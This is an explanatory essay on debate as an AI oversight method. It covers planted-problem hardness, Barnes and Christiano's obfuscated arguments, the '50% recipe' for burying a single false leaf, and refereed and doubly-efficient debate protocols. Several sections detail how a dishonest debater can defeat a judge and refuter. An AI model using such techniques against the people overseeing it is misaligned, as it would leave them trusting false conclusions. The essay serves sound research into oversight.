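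Barak and colleagues proved this for the sum-of-squares method, one of the strongest general methods for such problems. To explain it, they imagine that Alice plants a clique and shows the graph to Bob, who must say how likely vertex 17 is to be in the clique. With unlimited time, Bob would find the clique and answer 0 or 1. With limited time, he might start from k/n and raise it a little if vertex 17 has many neighbours. Sum-of-squares looks for a complete set of such probabilities that passes certain consistency checks. If no such set exists, the graph has no clique of size k.

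For ordinary random graphs, whose largest clique has only about 2 log n vertices, Barak and colleagues constructed probabilities that pass these checks and describe a nonexistent clique of nearly √n vertices. The degree-d version of the method, which takes about n^(O(d)) steps, therefore can't rule out cliques of up to n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)) vertices, where c is a constant. For any fixed d, the exponent approaches 1/2 as n grows.

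Hirahara and Shimizu offer a different kind of evidence by showing that many versions of the conjecture are equivalent. In one version, no efficient algorithm can find the clique. In another, no efficient algorithm can even tell a graph with a planted clique from an ordinary one with an advantage of at least 1/3. The advantage is the difference between the probabilities of answering "planted" in the two cases. The second version seems stronger, because detecting a clique seems easier than finding it.

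A detector that almost never errs is easy to turn into a finder. *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* (2025) does this for a related problem, where the planted solution consists of k vectors, one in each of k lists of length n. The refuter finds each vector by using the detector to determine which half of the list contains it, then which quarter, and so on. If the detector errs with probability δ, the search fails with probability at most about kδ log n. This bound is useless when δ is 1/3. Hirahara and Shimizu's main step was to amplify a weak detector or finder into one that almost never fails. By the same kind of argument, if the conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm finds the clique even with probability 1/nᶜ, for any constant c.

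They also proved that the conjecture is equivalent to a worst-case statement, that every efficient algorithm fails to find large cliques in some graphs that have no short description. Known results about the hardness of finding cliques in arbitrary graphs are similar, except that in those results the graphs may have short descriptions.

### The low-degree conjecture and its failure

Another common argument for hardness uses low-degree tests, which are polynomials in the edges of the graph. Counting edges is a test of degree one and counting triangles is a test of degree three. Samuel Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that if all tests of fairly low degree fail to distinguish a planted distribution from coin tosses, then all efficient algorithms fail too.

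Hopkins had to add conditions because of examples such as linear equations. Suppose the builder writes down random equations modulo 2 that all agree with a secret solution. Low-degree tests cannot distinguish these from random equations, which usually have no solution when there are many more equations than unknowns. But Gaussian elimination, which solves equations by cancelling one unknown at a time, finds the secret solution easily. It stops working if even a small share of the equations contain errors. Hopkins therefore required that a fixed share of the data first be replaced with fresh coin tosses, and that the planted distribution treat all vertices alike.

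The conjecture is false even with these conditions. In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) refuted a strong form of it, in which tests of higher degree correspond to algorithms that run for longer. They used error-correcting codes to plant a pattern in a graph. Tests of degree up to almost the number of vertices cannot detect the pattern, but a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm can.

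This left open whether the conjecture held for polynomial-time algorithms, until *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted that form too. Mao gives each vertex a hidden vector and applies a single random rule to each pair of vectors to decide whether the two vertices share an edge. Any small set of edges then looks exactly like coin tosses. To detect the pattern, Mao picks a few vertices as anchors and records which of them connect to each of about √n other vertices. The test multiplies these entries together in small groups and uses Gaussian elimination to check whether the resulting columns are linearly dependent. The columns are dependent in the planted graph, even after fresh coin tosses replace a small share of its edges, but almost never in a random graph.

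Neither result helps anyone find a planted clique, which has none of this algebraic structure. Buhai and colleagues still regard the failure of low-degree tests as evidence of hardness. But it is weaker evidence than it was, since a structure with a hidden flaw can look random to every such test even though a method nobody had thought to try detects the flaw easily. Refuters may also get better at inventing such methods. Mao reports reaching the final construction over several rounds of discussion with the AI model GPT 5.6.

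### Detecting, finding and certifying

Three tasks have come up so far. Detection is deciding whether a graph has a planted clique or is an ordinary random graph. Finding means producing the clique. Certification means proving that a graph has no clique of size k. (The literature calls this last task refutation, because it refutes the existence of a clique, but here it is what an honest debater must do to prove a true claim.)

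Anyone who can find planted cliques can detect them, by searching a graph and checking whether the search finds one. Anyone who can certify can also detect, since a graph that passes has no planted clique. But Barak and colleagues know of no way to turn a method for finding into one for certifying, or the reverse.

Certification is demanding because Hirahara and Shimizu require the algorithm to flag every graph that contains a clique of size k, however it was built, and to clear at least a noticeable share of random graphs. In the example with 10,000 vertices, a refuter who grows cliques at random for a few months and finds nothing has good evidence that nobody planted a clique of 50 at random. But an adversary might have arranged the edges so that random growth rarely leads to the clique. To rule this out by growing cliques step by step, the refuter must go through all 2.3 × 10²⁰ of them,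 or somewhat fewer if it abandons those with too few common neighbours.

In a debate, the graph corresponds to a long argument and the clique to a flaw, a set of steps that look fine separately but can't all be right together. The judge must decide whether the argument is sound or flawed, which is detection. An honest debater attacking a flawed argument has to find the flaw. When an honest debater defends a sound argument, the liar can allege that there is a flaw somewhere in it, and proving that there is none is certification.

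The judge can do slightly better than chance by counting edges. Planting a clique of k vertices adds about k²/4 edges on average. With 10,000 vertices and a clique of 50, the extra 612 edges are about a sixth of the standard deviation of the total. If half of all graphs have a planted clique, a judge who guesses "planted" whenever the edge count is above average will be right about 53% of the time. *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (Nagda and Raghavendra, 2025) proves that if the planted clique conjecture is true, no efficient test does noticeably better for cliques in the hard range. The advantage over chance is proportional to k²/n, where n is the number of vertices, so for cliques of size n^0.4 it shrinks towards zero as the graph grows.

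Hirahara and Shimizu describe a recent paper whose results assumed that no efficient test has an advantage as large as 1/n. Counting edges has an advantage of about k²/n, so the assumption was false and the results no longer followed. Hirahara and Shimizu also show how to repair the results.

Other planted structures can be much easier to detect than to find. In the planted dense subgraph problem, members of the hidden group are more likely than other vertices to share edges, but they need not form a clique. A large group with slightly more edges than usual can noticeably raise the graph's total edge count without making any single member stand out. *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* (2023) argues that such gaps exist, assuming a variant of the planted clique conjecture. In this variant, the vertices are divided into k equal blocks, and the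 clique is known to have exactly one member in each. Even with this hint, low-degree tests and statistical averages still seem to need a clique of about √n vertices.

If arguments behave like dense subgraphs, a judge may be able to tell that an argument is flawed even when no debater can locate the flaw, as with obfuscated arguments, but if they behave like planted cliques of size below √n, the judge will do little better than guess whether there is a flaw at all.

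### Planting without a trace

The builder could remove even the small surplus of edges by deleting 612 edges outside the clique, but the graph would still have slightly too many triangles. This surplus is harder to detect. In a triangle count adjusted for the effect of extra edges, the clique's 19,600 triangles shift the total by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. If the builder corrected the number of triangles too, some larger pattern would still appear too often.

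Planting that avoids such traces is called quiet. One way to do it is to plant a small clique. Alston and Wo (2017), in *On Cryptanalysis via Approximation of Cryptographic Primitives*, describe a one-way function that Ari Juels and Marcus Peinado built this way. The function takes a random graph and a set of vertices and turns the set into a clique. If the clique has fewer than 2 log n vertices, the new graph is almost as likely to have come from coin tosses as from planting. But ordinary random graphs also have cliques of that size, so nobody would believe a builder who denied that the graph had one.

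Nagda and Raghavendra show how to plant large cliques quietly, assuming the planted clique conjecture. They start with ordinary planting and slightly adjust the probability of each graph, so that counts of edges, triangles and other small patterns come out almost exactly as they would by chance. They then add a little more randomness while roughly preserving the clique's size, and prove that no efficient test does much better on the result than low-degree tests do. For any constant c, the builder can make the advantage of every efficient test smaller than 1/n^c. Quieter planting takes the builder longer, but still only polynomial time.

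In planted k-SAT, removing one trace of the planted solution can create another. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations. An assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies a clause if it makes at least one of the three entries true. A given assignment fails to satisfy a random clause with probability 1/8, so with 1,000 variables and 6,000 random clauses, the expected number of assignments that satisfy every clause is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰⁰, or less than 10⁻⁴⁶. To plant a solution, the builder chooses an assignment and keeps only clauses that it satisfies. The builder can then falsely claim that the formula has no solution.

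This planting is far from quiet, because the builder has excluded one of the eight possible patterns of true and false in a clause, the one in which all three entries are false. In the remaining seven patterns, 12 of the 21 entries are true, so each variable tends to appear in the form that the secret assignment makes true. With 6,000 clauses, a refuter who sets each variable to match its more common form will get nearly three quarters of the variables right.

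To remove the bias, the builder can keep only clauses with an odd number of true entries. Of the four such patterns, three have one true entry and one has three, so exactly half of the entries are true. But this condition is a linear equation modulo 2, so the refuter can find the secret assignment by Gaussian elimination, which makes the flaw easier to find than before. To stop this, the builder has to add errors to some of the equations, and can then only claim, falsely, that no assignment satisfies nearly all of them.

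The same example shows the limits of evidence from restricted algorithms, since one powerful method can fail where another succeeds. Barak and colleagues recall that sum-of-squares can't rule out a solution to random linear equations with three variables each, even when no assignment satisfies much more than half of them. Gaussian elimination quickly rules one out.

### Codes built on planted problems

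Encryption schemes are a practical test of hidden structures, because attackers have a reason to look for traces of them. In 2016, Hudoba proposed a scheme based on hiding a clique in a modified random graph. Ghosal and colleagues report that a 2024 attack recovered its secret key in polynomial time. The attack shows that a hidden structure may not be safe even if it resembles one that has resisted attack for decades. It doesn't threaten the ordinary planted clique problem, since Hudoba had changed the graph.

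By contrast, the public-key scheme of Ghosal and colleagues is provably secure if their two conjectures, about planted clique and noisy linear equations, are true. The key's owner starts with a random graph containing a planted clique and converts the graph into a system of equations. The clique is the trapdoor. It produces a small set of equations with fewer unknowns than equations, and someone who knows the clique can combine these equations so that all the unknowns cancel.

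To send a bit, another person publishes right-hand sides for the equations. These are either random or computed from a hidden solution, with occasional errors. The owner knows a small set of equations whose unknowns cancel when combined, and combines their right-hand sides in the same way. The result is usually zero if the right-hand sides came from a hidden solution, and usually nonzero if they were random. Without the clique, a small set of equations would contain too many different unknowns to cancel, and an attacker can't tell whether the equations came from a graph with a clique.

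The conversion builds a much larger graph. Its vertices are small groups of the old vertices, and the owner discards most of these groups at random. Two groups share an edge if together they form a clique in the old graph. This makes the ordinary parts of the graph very sparse but leaves the planted part dense. The conversion works only if the groups get larger as n grows, which makes the new graph more than polynomially larger than the old one. Ghosal and colleagues therefore need planted clique to be hard even for algorithms that take n to the power (log n)^α steps, for some α between 0 and 1, not just for polynomial ones. They also need the noisy equations to be hard whenever every small set of equations contains many different unknowns. At the error rates they use, nobody knows how to get public-key encryption from the equations alone.

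The scheme still depends on a problem that a refuter can solve in quasi-polynomial time. Liu and colleagues consider this inconvenient for cryptography, where designers usually want an attack to take exponential time. They propose a planted problem that might require that much time. The builder publishes m tables instead of a graph. Each is an n-by-n table of numbers from a finite field (a number system with only q elements) and gives a rule for combining two vectors into a number. The planted object is a d-dimensional space of vectors in which every table gives zero for every pair. The builder claims that no such space exists, which would almost certainly be true if the tables were random and d were large enough.

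If m is about n/log n, the largest space that occurs naturally has dimension about 2 log n, like the largest natural clique. But the refuter has far more possibilities to search, because n coordinates allow qⁿ different vectors, while a graph of the same size has only n vertices. Trying all spaces of dimension 3 log n takes up to q^(cn log n) steps for some constant c, although the tables contain only about n³/log n numbers.

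Liu and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for spaces whose dimension is at least n/2. They conjecture that for some constant C of at least 3, finding a space of dimension n/C takes exponential time. If they are right, the builder could make the refuter's work grow exponentially while the builder's own work and the judge's check grow only polynomially. So far, the evidence for the conjecture is that they failed to find a faster method and ran some computer experiments, whereas researchers have been attacking planted clique for more than thirty years.

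## The case from debates between people: flaws that neither side can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe practice debates about physics that they ran between people. They concluded that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even for the debater who constructed it. This differs from planting a clique, where the person who plants it knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for the problem.

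### Wrong somewhere

In what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are false. The argument has too many steps to check one by one, and a few false steps are enough to make it fail. The refuter can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

This does harm because honest arguments can look the same. An honest debater may also need a long argument in which a single mistake would be fatal, and the liar can then claim that it contains one. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who says that some step is wrong without identifying it. Checking a step is unlikely to tell the judge which case it is, because every step of the honest argument is right and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

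Barnes and Christiano add the condition that the honest debater can't convince the judge that the other side would have found a flaw if there were one. The honest debater may be sure of this, but only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to pass on in a debate.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the problem as a flaw buried in a subclaim that is easy to produce but extremely hard to refute. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the false subclaim may be easy to refute once someone looks at it, but it is hard to know where to look.

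It matters that the builder doesn't know where the flaw is, because Irving and colleagues wanted each system to debate a copy of itself. In *Writeup*, a report on their 2019 work, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues assume that each copy knows everything the other knows. If so, the refuter knows the location of any flaw the builder deliberately plants, and a flaw can stay hidden from the refuter only if the builder can't locate it either.

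The team ran into the problem when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes squirts water farther than the other. She believed that without friction the water must go equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which implies that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe has higher pressure and so squirts water farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake. She could have returned to the perpetual motion argument, but the team wanted debates to end with one small claim that the judge could check. They doubted that a judge could weigh two large arguments in an unfamiliar subject.

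Barnes and colleagues also worked out how a liar could exploit a debate about counting, such as the one about how many primes lie below a large number. Suppose both debaters know the true total but can only estimate the counts for long ranges. The liar overstates the total by 8, estimates the count for each half, and then raises both estimates equally until they add up to the false total. The count for each half is now about 4 too high on average, which is well within the error of the estimates, so the refuter can't tell which half to challenge.

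Ten rounds of halving produce 1,024 possible short ranges, and the liar has to overstate each by only 8/1,024 on average. Counts are whole numbers, so if estimates for short ranges are accurate enough, the liar can give the right count for nearly all of them and a wrong one for about eight. A refuter who picks halves at random will reach a wrong count less than 1% of the time.

### No factor below X, none above X

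Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048. The question is whether it has any prime factors (other than itself, if it were prime). The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows that the number is composite, and gives a proof in two steps:

1. A certain lemma is true.
2. The lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

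1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The liar concludes that the number has no prime factors. The liar picks X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false, but not which one. A debater who always knew which claim to challenge could factor the number by making the liar split the range repeatedly.

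The first round, taken literally, is easier for the honest debater than this. RSA-2048 has one prime factor below its square root and one above, so the second claim is false if X is below the square root, and the first is false if X is above it. But the liar can avoid this by claiming only that the smaller factor is neither below X nor between X and the square root. If both primes have 1,024 bits, as is usual, the smaller one lies in a range of about 7 × 10³⁰⁷ numbers. Reducing this range to a single number takes 1,023 rounds of halving, and an honest debater who guesses in every round has less than one chance in 10³⁰⁷ of arriving at the factor.

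The liar can also copy the honest debater's complaint and say that one of the two steps in the primality proof must be wrong, but it's hard to know which. As the debaters break the steps down further, both debates arrive at a small claim that one side calls certain and the other calls very likely. Barnes and Christiano's rules could distinguish the two cases only by checking enough of the honest argument to establish that it contains no mistakes. Anyone able to check that much doesn't need a debate, because both debaters can write out their whole proofs and an AI model trained to imitate a human checker can go through them.

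Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble for debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about primality tests is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The liar's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence that there isn't one. Judges could also learn to reject arguments like the liar's. But mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, and Barnes and Christiano expected that in practice, dishonest arguments would often be harder to tell from honest ones than in this example.

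The hard problem in this example came with the question, so neither debater had to plant it, and everyone knows that it has a solution, as with the guaranteed search problems of Pass and Venkitasubramaniam. On most subjects, the builder has to create the difficulty.

### The 50% recipe

In Barnes and Christiano's general method, the builder repeats one step. To defend an answer, the builder looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to help support the answer if the judge wrongly assumes it is true. The builder then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.

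If the answer is wrong, then the subclaim, the implication from it to the answer, or both must be false. The refuter would challenge the subclaim if it were almost certainly false, and the implication if the subclaim were almost certainly true. If the subclaim is 50% likely to be true, the refuter has no reason to prefer either challenge.

The builder then defends whichever claim the refuter challenges by making the same move again. If the refuter ever challenges a true claim, the builder is defending the truth from then on. Otherwise, the builder keeps gaining false claims that it may assume, and with enough of these, almost anything is easy to defend.

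The method is easiest to check in formal logic. Let F be the false claim, and let A be a proposition that is 50% likely to be true. The builder claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F, or "if A, then F"

An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second is false. Since F is false, (2) is true exactly when A is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and the refuter can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

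Suppose the refuter challenges (1). The builder could pick another proposition B and claim B and B ⇒ A. But if A is true, B might still be false, and the builder would then have put a new error into a part of the argument that had none. Barnes and Christiano avoid this by using two different claims:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

Together these imply A. If A is true, both are true, because an implication with a true second part is always true. If A is false, exactly one of them is true, which is (1.1) if B is false and (1.2) if B is true.

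If the refuter challenges (2) instead, the builder does the same with a third proposition, C:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The claims at the bottom, which nobody has broken down any further, are called leaves. Exactly one of the four is false:

| A | Other proposition | False leaf |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | (2.1) |
| True | C is false | (2.2) |
| False | B is true | (1.1) |
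| False | B is false | (1.2) |

If the propositions are independent and each is 50% likely to be true, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one. The builder can apply the same move to any claim, so exactly one leaf is false no matter how many times the builder repeats it.

### One false leaf in a million

After 20 levels, the tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, but the builder never has to write them all out. In each round, the builder states two subclaims and the refuter challenges one, so a whole debate uses 20 propositions and 40 subclaims.

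The subclaims don't have to become very long either. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A is equivalent to "A or B", and B ⇒ A to "A or not B". Each leaf is therefore a claim that at least one of about twenty statements is true. It is false only if all of them are false, which has a probability of one in 1,048,576. A refuter who chooses at random in each round has the same chance of reaching the false leaf.

The difficulty of finding the flaw comes entirely from the assumption that neither side knows whether the propositions are true, not from the size of the tree. If the refuter knew whether A was true, it would know which half of the tree contained the false leaf. By settling one proposition in each round, it could reach that leaf in 20 rounds. Even partial knowledge helps a lot. A refuter who judges each proposition correctly 60% of the time reaches the false leaf in about one debate in 27,000, and one who is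 right 90% of the time reaches it in about one debate in eight.

The builder therefore needs propositions that are hard to settle, but the judge must still be able to check the leaf at the end. If the judge checks it by settling the twenty propositions one at a time, the refuter can do the same and find the flaw. RSA-2048 meets both requirements. Nobody knows a practical way to settle which half of the range contains the smaller factor, but at the end of the debate the judge can test a single number with one division.

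The example from logic doesn't establish that ordinary subjects offer propositions like this. For that, Barnes and Christiano relied on their experience with physics.

### Debates about physics

In the physics debates, one person honestly defended the right answer to a problem and another defended a wrong one. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky questions that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level goes down, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

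The debaters, some of them team members and others contractors, knew more physics than the judges. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, a call for participants from August 2020, offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months. It also asked for people who would try to defeat the rules' safeguards against dishonesty. Barnes planned to start with a small pilot, and to consider adding participants or offering prizes for dishonest wins only if the pilot revealed no problems with the debate rules.

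The first judges came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and many rushed their work. The team then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the results still weren't reliable. Later judges came from another recruiting service, Positly. To qualify, they had to correctly answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected careful people who would still find the debate problems hard.

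In the early debates, liars used simpler tricks than obfuscation. They evaded questions, or used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one place and the ice with its air bubble in another. The team responded by limiting arguments to 250 characters, making each round about a single disputed claim, and letting debaters question a copy of their opponent who hadn't seen the later rounds. With human debaters, a teammate could play the copy. This questioning exposes liars who change their story, but it can miss someone making an obfuscated argument, who can tell the same story throughout.

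Barnes and Christiano give three examples of obfuscated arguments, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree of questions, and every question has an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the smaller questions should together imply the dishonest answer to the question above them. The argument has a flaw wherever this implication fails, or wherever a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws without looking at every question in the tree. Near the top, they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics problem they were studying.

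For comparison, they started writing honest arguments in the same form. These had around 30 questions before the trees were half complete. In one, about three icebergs, they had written more than 20 questions and reached the end of only one branch. They thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge ruled on one of these questions, because they hadn't considered which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. So an argument isn't necessarily dishonest because it is long and complex, or because the debater reached its conclusion without using that argument. Honest debaters also have to replace their intuitions with steps that a judge can follow.

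At the ends of the branches, the largest gap between the debaters' probabilities was about 100% against 96%. If thirty steps each have an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%. A liar can therefore attack an honest argument by raising a little doubt about each step, without calling any single step unlikely.

Judges find such small differences hard to settle. Barnes and Christiano scored debaters by how well their probabilities matched the judge's view of the truth. With a logarithmic score, a judge should prefer one debater's 99.9% to another's 96% only if at least 98.9% sure that the step is right. Barnes and Christiano found that judges would often need to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

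They give no figures for how often obfuscated arguments won, how long people took to build them, or how long anyone searched for the flaws. A reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts who might find the flaws, and learned that they hadn't done so systematically. The reader had noticed that in the argument about the ball, the honest debater doubted every part equally, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. This could mean that the flaw was very well hidden, or just that this debater hadn't found it.

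In her interview with Filan, Barnes said that the team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that debaters could do this. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone with practice could become good at making them. She said she might be suspicious of some arguments in mechanics, because arguments about energy are generally simpler than arguments about forces, but she would have no such instincts about quantum physics. The debates are therefore good evidence that people can write arguments whose flaws they can't easily find themselves, but much weaker evidence that an equally skilled opponent would fail to find those flaws.

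### What efficient debaters can support

Before these debates, the theory had looked very favourable. Irving and colleagues' theorem covered all of PSPACE, where only memory is limited, and Barnes and colleagues found that questioning copies of the opponent extended this to NEXP, which allows exponentially long proofs. But both results assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have to be efficient, a judge can trust only claims in MA, a much smaller class.

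MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power who may be lying, writes a proof of a claim. The proof must have polynomial length. Arthur, who has polynomial time and can toss coins, decides whether to accept it. A problem is in MA if some proof makes Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3 when the claim is true, and no proof makes him accept with probability above 1/3 when the claim is false. Arthur can make errors as rare as he likes by repeating the check. MA is like NP, except that the checker can use randomness.

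Barnes and Christiano attribute the limit to the fact that debate lets a judge trust a long argument only if the refuter would have found any flaw in it. An efficient refuter can examine only a polynomial number of steps. If the argument is short enough to examine in full, the debaters can write it all down for Arthur to check. If it is much longer and the refuter has no idea where the flaw is, the refuter can only try steps at random, which Arthur can also do. The argument serves as Merlin's proof, and finding it may have taken a great deal of training.

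Random checks work well if the argument fails only when many of its steps are wrong. If at least 1% of the steps must be false to overturn the conclusion, 500 random checks will find a false one more than 99% of the time. The same number of checks will find the single false leaf in the tree of 1,048,576 leaves less than 0.05% of the time.

The difference between the two classes is large, as far as anyone knows. Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle how many primes lie below an enormous number, but nobody knows how to write a short proof of the total that Arthur could check. Irving and colleagues match a debate of only two moves, in which Alice makes one statement, Bob replies and the judge decides, to a class that contains all of MA. If Barnes and Christiano are right, efficient debaters can support no more in a long debate than unlimited debaters could in two moves.

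Barnes and Christiano thought this limit had caused serious problems in their debates between people. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The concepts that led them to the answer may also be of little use for finding the flaw in someone else's argument. Barnes knew about perpetual motion, but she couldn't tell from this which step of the argument from Bernoulli's principle was wrong.

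They concluded that debate might still verify arguments too large for a person to understand alone, as long as these were either robust to a few errors or small compared with the computation used in training. They believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified by arguments of either kind. (Later protocols try to avoid the limit by having the opponent give probabilities for the subclaims instead of picking out a false one.)

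AI systems may have the same difficulty with knowledge learned from large amounts of data. Barnes gave Filan the example of a system that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the system could state how well the rule did on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to challenge whichever figure was wrong. But neither debater is likely to remember how the rule did on each half, so an opponent who suspected the figures were too high wouldn't know which one to challenge.

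## The opposing case: hardness can also serve the honest side

In Barnes's last example, the opponent cannot locate the error because the system gives only two figures, one for each half of the training data. If the system had to report how its rule did on every item, the opponent could go through the list until he found a false entry, and the judge could check that entry alone. This might take a long time, but the opponent would not need any insight into where the error was.

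### A referee for two computers

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, apply this idea to a client with a weak computer who hires several servers to run a program. At least one server is honest, but the client doesn't know which. If all the servers report the same result, it must be right. If two disagree, the client referees.

Suppose the program takes a billion steps, and the two servers agree on the machine's state at the start but not at the end. The referee asks both for the state after 500 million steps. If their answers differ, the disagreement began in the first half; otherwise, it began in the second. Repeating this halving about 30 times narrows the dispute to a single step, with the servers agreeing on the state before it but not after it. The referee runs that step and sees which server gave a false result. *opML* (2024) describes a system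 that settles disputes about machine-learning programs this way, with a small program on a blockchain as the referee.

The state of a machine can fill gigabytes, so the servers send a hash of it instead. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, and it is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A liar who found two states with the same hash could defend one in an early round and switch to the other later. With a 256-bit hash, such pairs must exist, because there are more possible states than hashes, but finding one by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, so here the liar is the one who faces the hard problem. Canetti and colleagues assume only collision resistance for their protocol, which covers every efficiently computable function.

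The honest server can always find the false step because running the program gave it the correct state at every point. It had to run the program anyway to get the answer, so refuting a lie takes little more computation than answering truthfully.

People have built working systems on this principle. Canetti and colleagues tested a prototype for Windows programs on commercial cloud servers and found it practical. *Verde* (2025) adapts the method to the training of neural networks, where two trainers narrow their dispute to the first operation on which they differ. The referee can identify a wrong operation from the model's specification, and can check disputed inputs against the results of earlier operations, on which both trainers agree. The referee has to run the operation only if the trainers agree about everything except its output. Every operation must be deterministic, or two honest trainers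 could get different results. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of Canetti and colleagues' protocols is in commercial use, where it gives competing parties a reason to be truthful.

### Arguments written out in full

A computer can rerun a disputed step of a program, but many arguments contain steps that only a person can judge, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. The debaters can predict what people would say, but only the judge can ask an actual person, and the aim is to do this as rarely as possible. The simplest version of their debate has three moves:

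1. Alice writes out every step of her argument, including her prediction wherever a step needs human judgement.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it depends on.
3. The judge checks that step alone, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the task himself and comparing. If her conclusion is true and she has made no mistakes, Bob has no error to point to. For a task of T steps, an honest debater on either side needs O(T log T) time, or at most some constant times T log T. The log T factor comes from keeping one's place among the T steps, which takes about log T bits, or 30 bits for a billion steps. The judge's time is O(l log T), where l is the length of a question to the oracle, and the number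 of questions doesn't grow with T. In the contract example, a person would read a few sentences however long the contract was.

These bounds hold even if the liar has unlimited computing power. In Irving and colleagues' theorem, the honest debater might need unlimited power too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their version doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently, and they say it makes telling the truth easier than lying. That description is slightly generous, because a liar can write a billion steps of nonsense faster than Bob can check them. But Bob's work exceeds the liar's by a factor of at most about a constant times log T, so a refuter with moderately more computing power can keep up with arguments of any practical length.

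The builder's earlier tricks work poorly under this rule. The builder tossed 50 million coins to make the graph with a planted clique of 50. To argue in full that the graph has no such clique, it would have to list about 2.3 × 10²⁰ smaller cliques, or 4.6 trillion for every coin it tossed. At least one entry would be wrong, and a refuter could find it by going through the list. Likewise, to deny that a string came from a generator, the builder would have to write out the generator's run on every seed.

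The builder can avoid this work only by compressing it, for example by writing "no clique of 50 contains vertex 17" as a single step. The refuter might need a long search to show that this step is false. If every step is small enough to check directly, the refuter can find any flaw by checking each one, so a flaw can go undetected only in a step that the builder has asserted without writing it out.

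### When people disagree

Two people may answer the same question differently, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend their protocol to allow for this. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and her instructions tell her to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. For a given study, she states the probability that a randomly chosen person would see a clear flaw, say 3/4, rather than predicting a yes or no. She and Bob, the other debater, then each contribute a number between 0 and 1, add the two and drop the whole part. This gives a random number that neither can control, and it decides whether the argument continues with a yes or a no. If Bob thinks 3/4 is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge polls people about that study.

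Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that the chance of the final answer being yes changes by at most K times the largest error in any single probability. A small error does little harm when the question is what share of a population agrees with something, but when the question is whether the number of people who agree is odd, one mistaken answer reverses the result.

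The judge must poll a number of people proportional to K², so the method saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. The constants are also large, so even for K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. That number is the same for an argument of any length, and a tighter proof might reduce it, but nobody could run the protocol in this form.

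### What the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by the number of bits the judge must read. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer to a question. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ s bits, plus three bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, the total is 23 bits.

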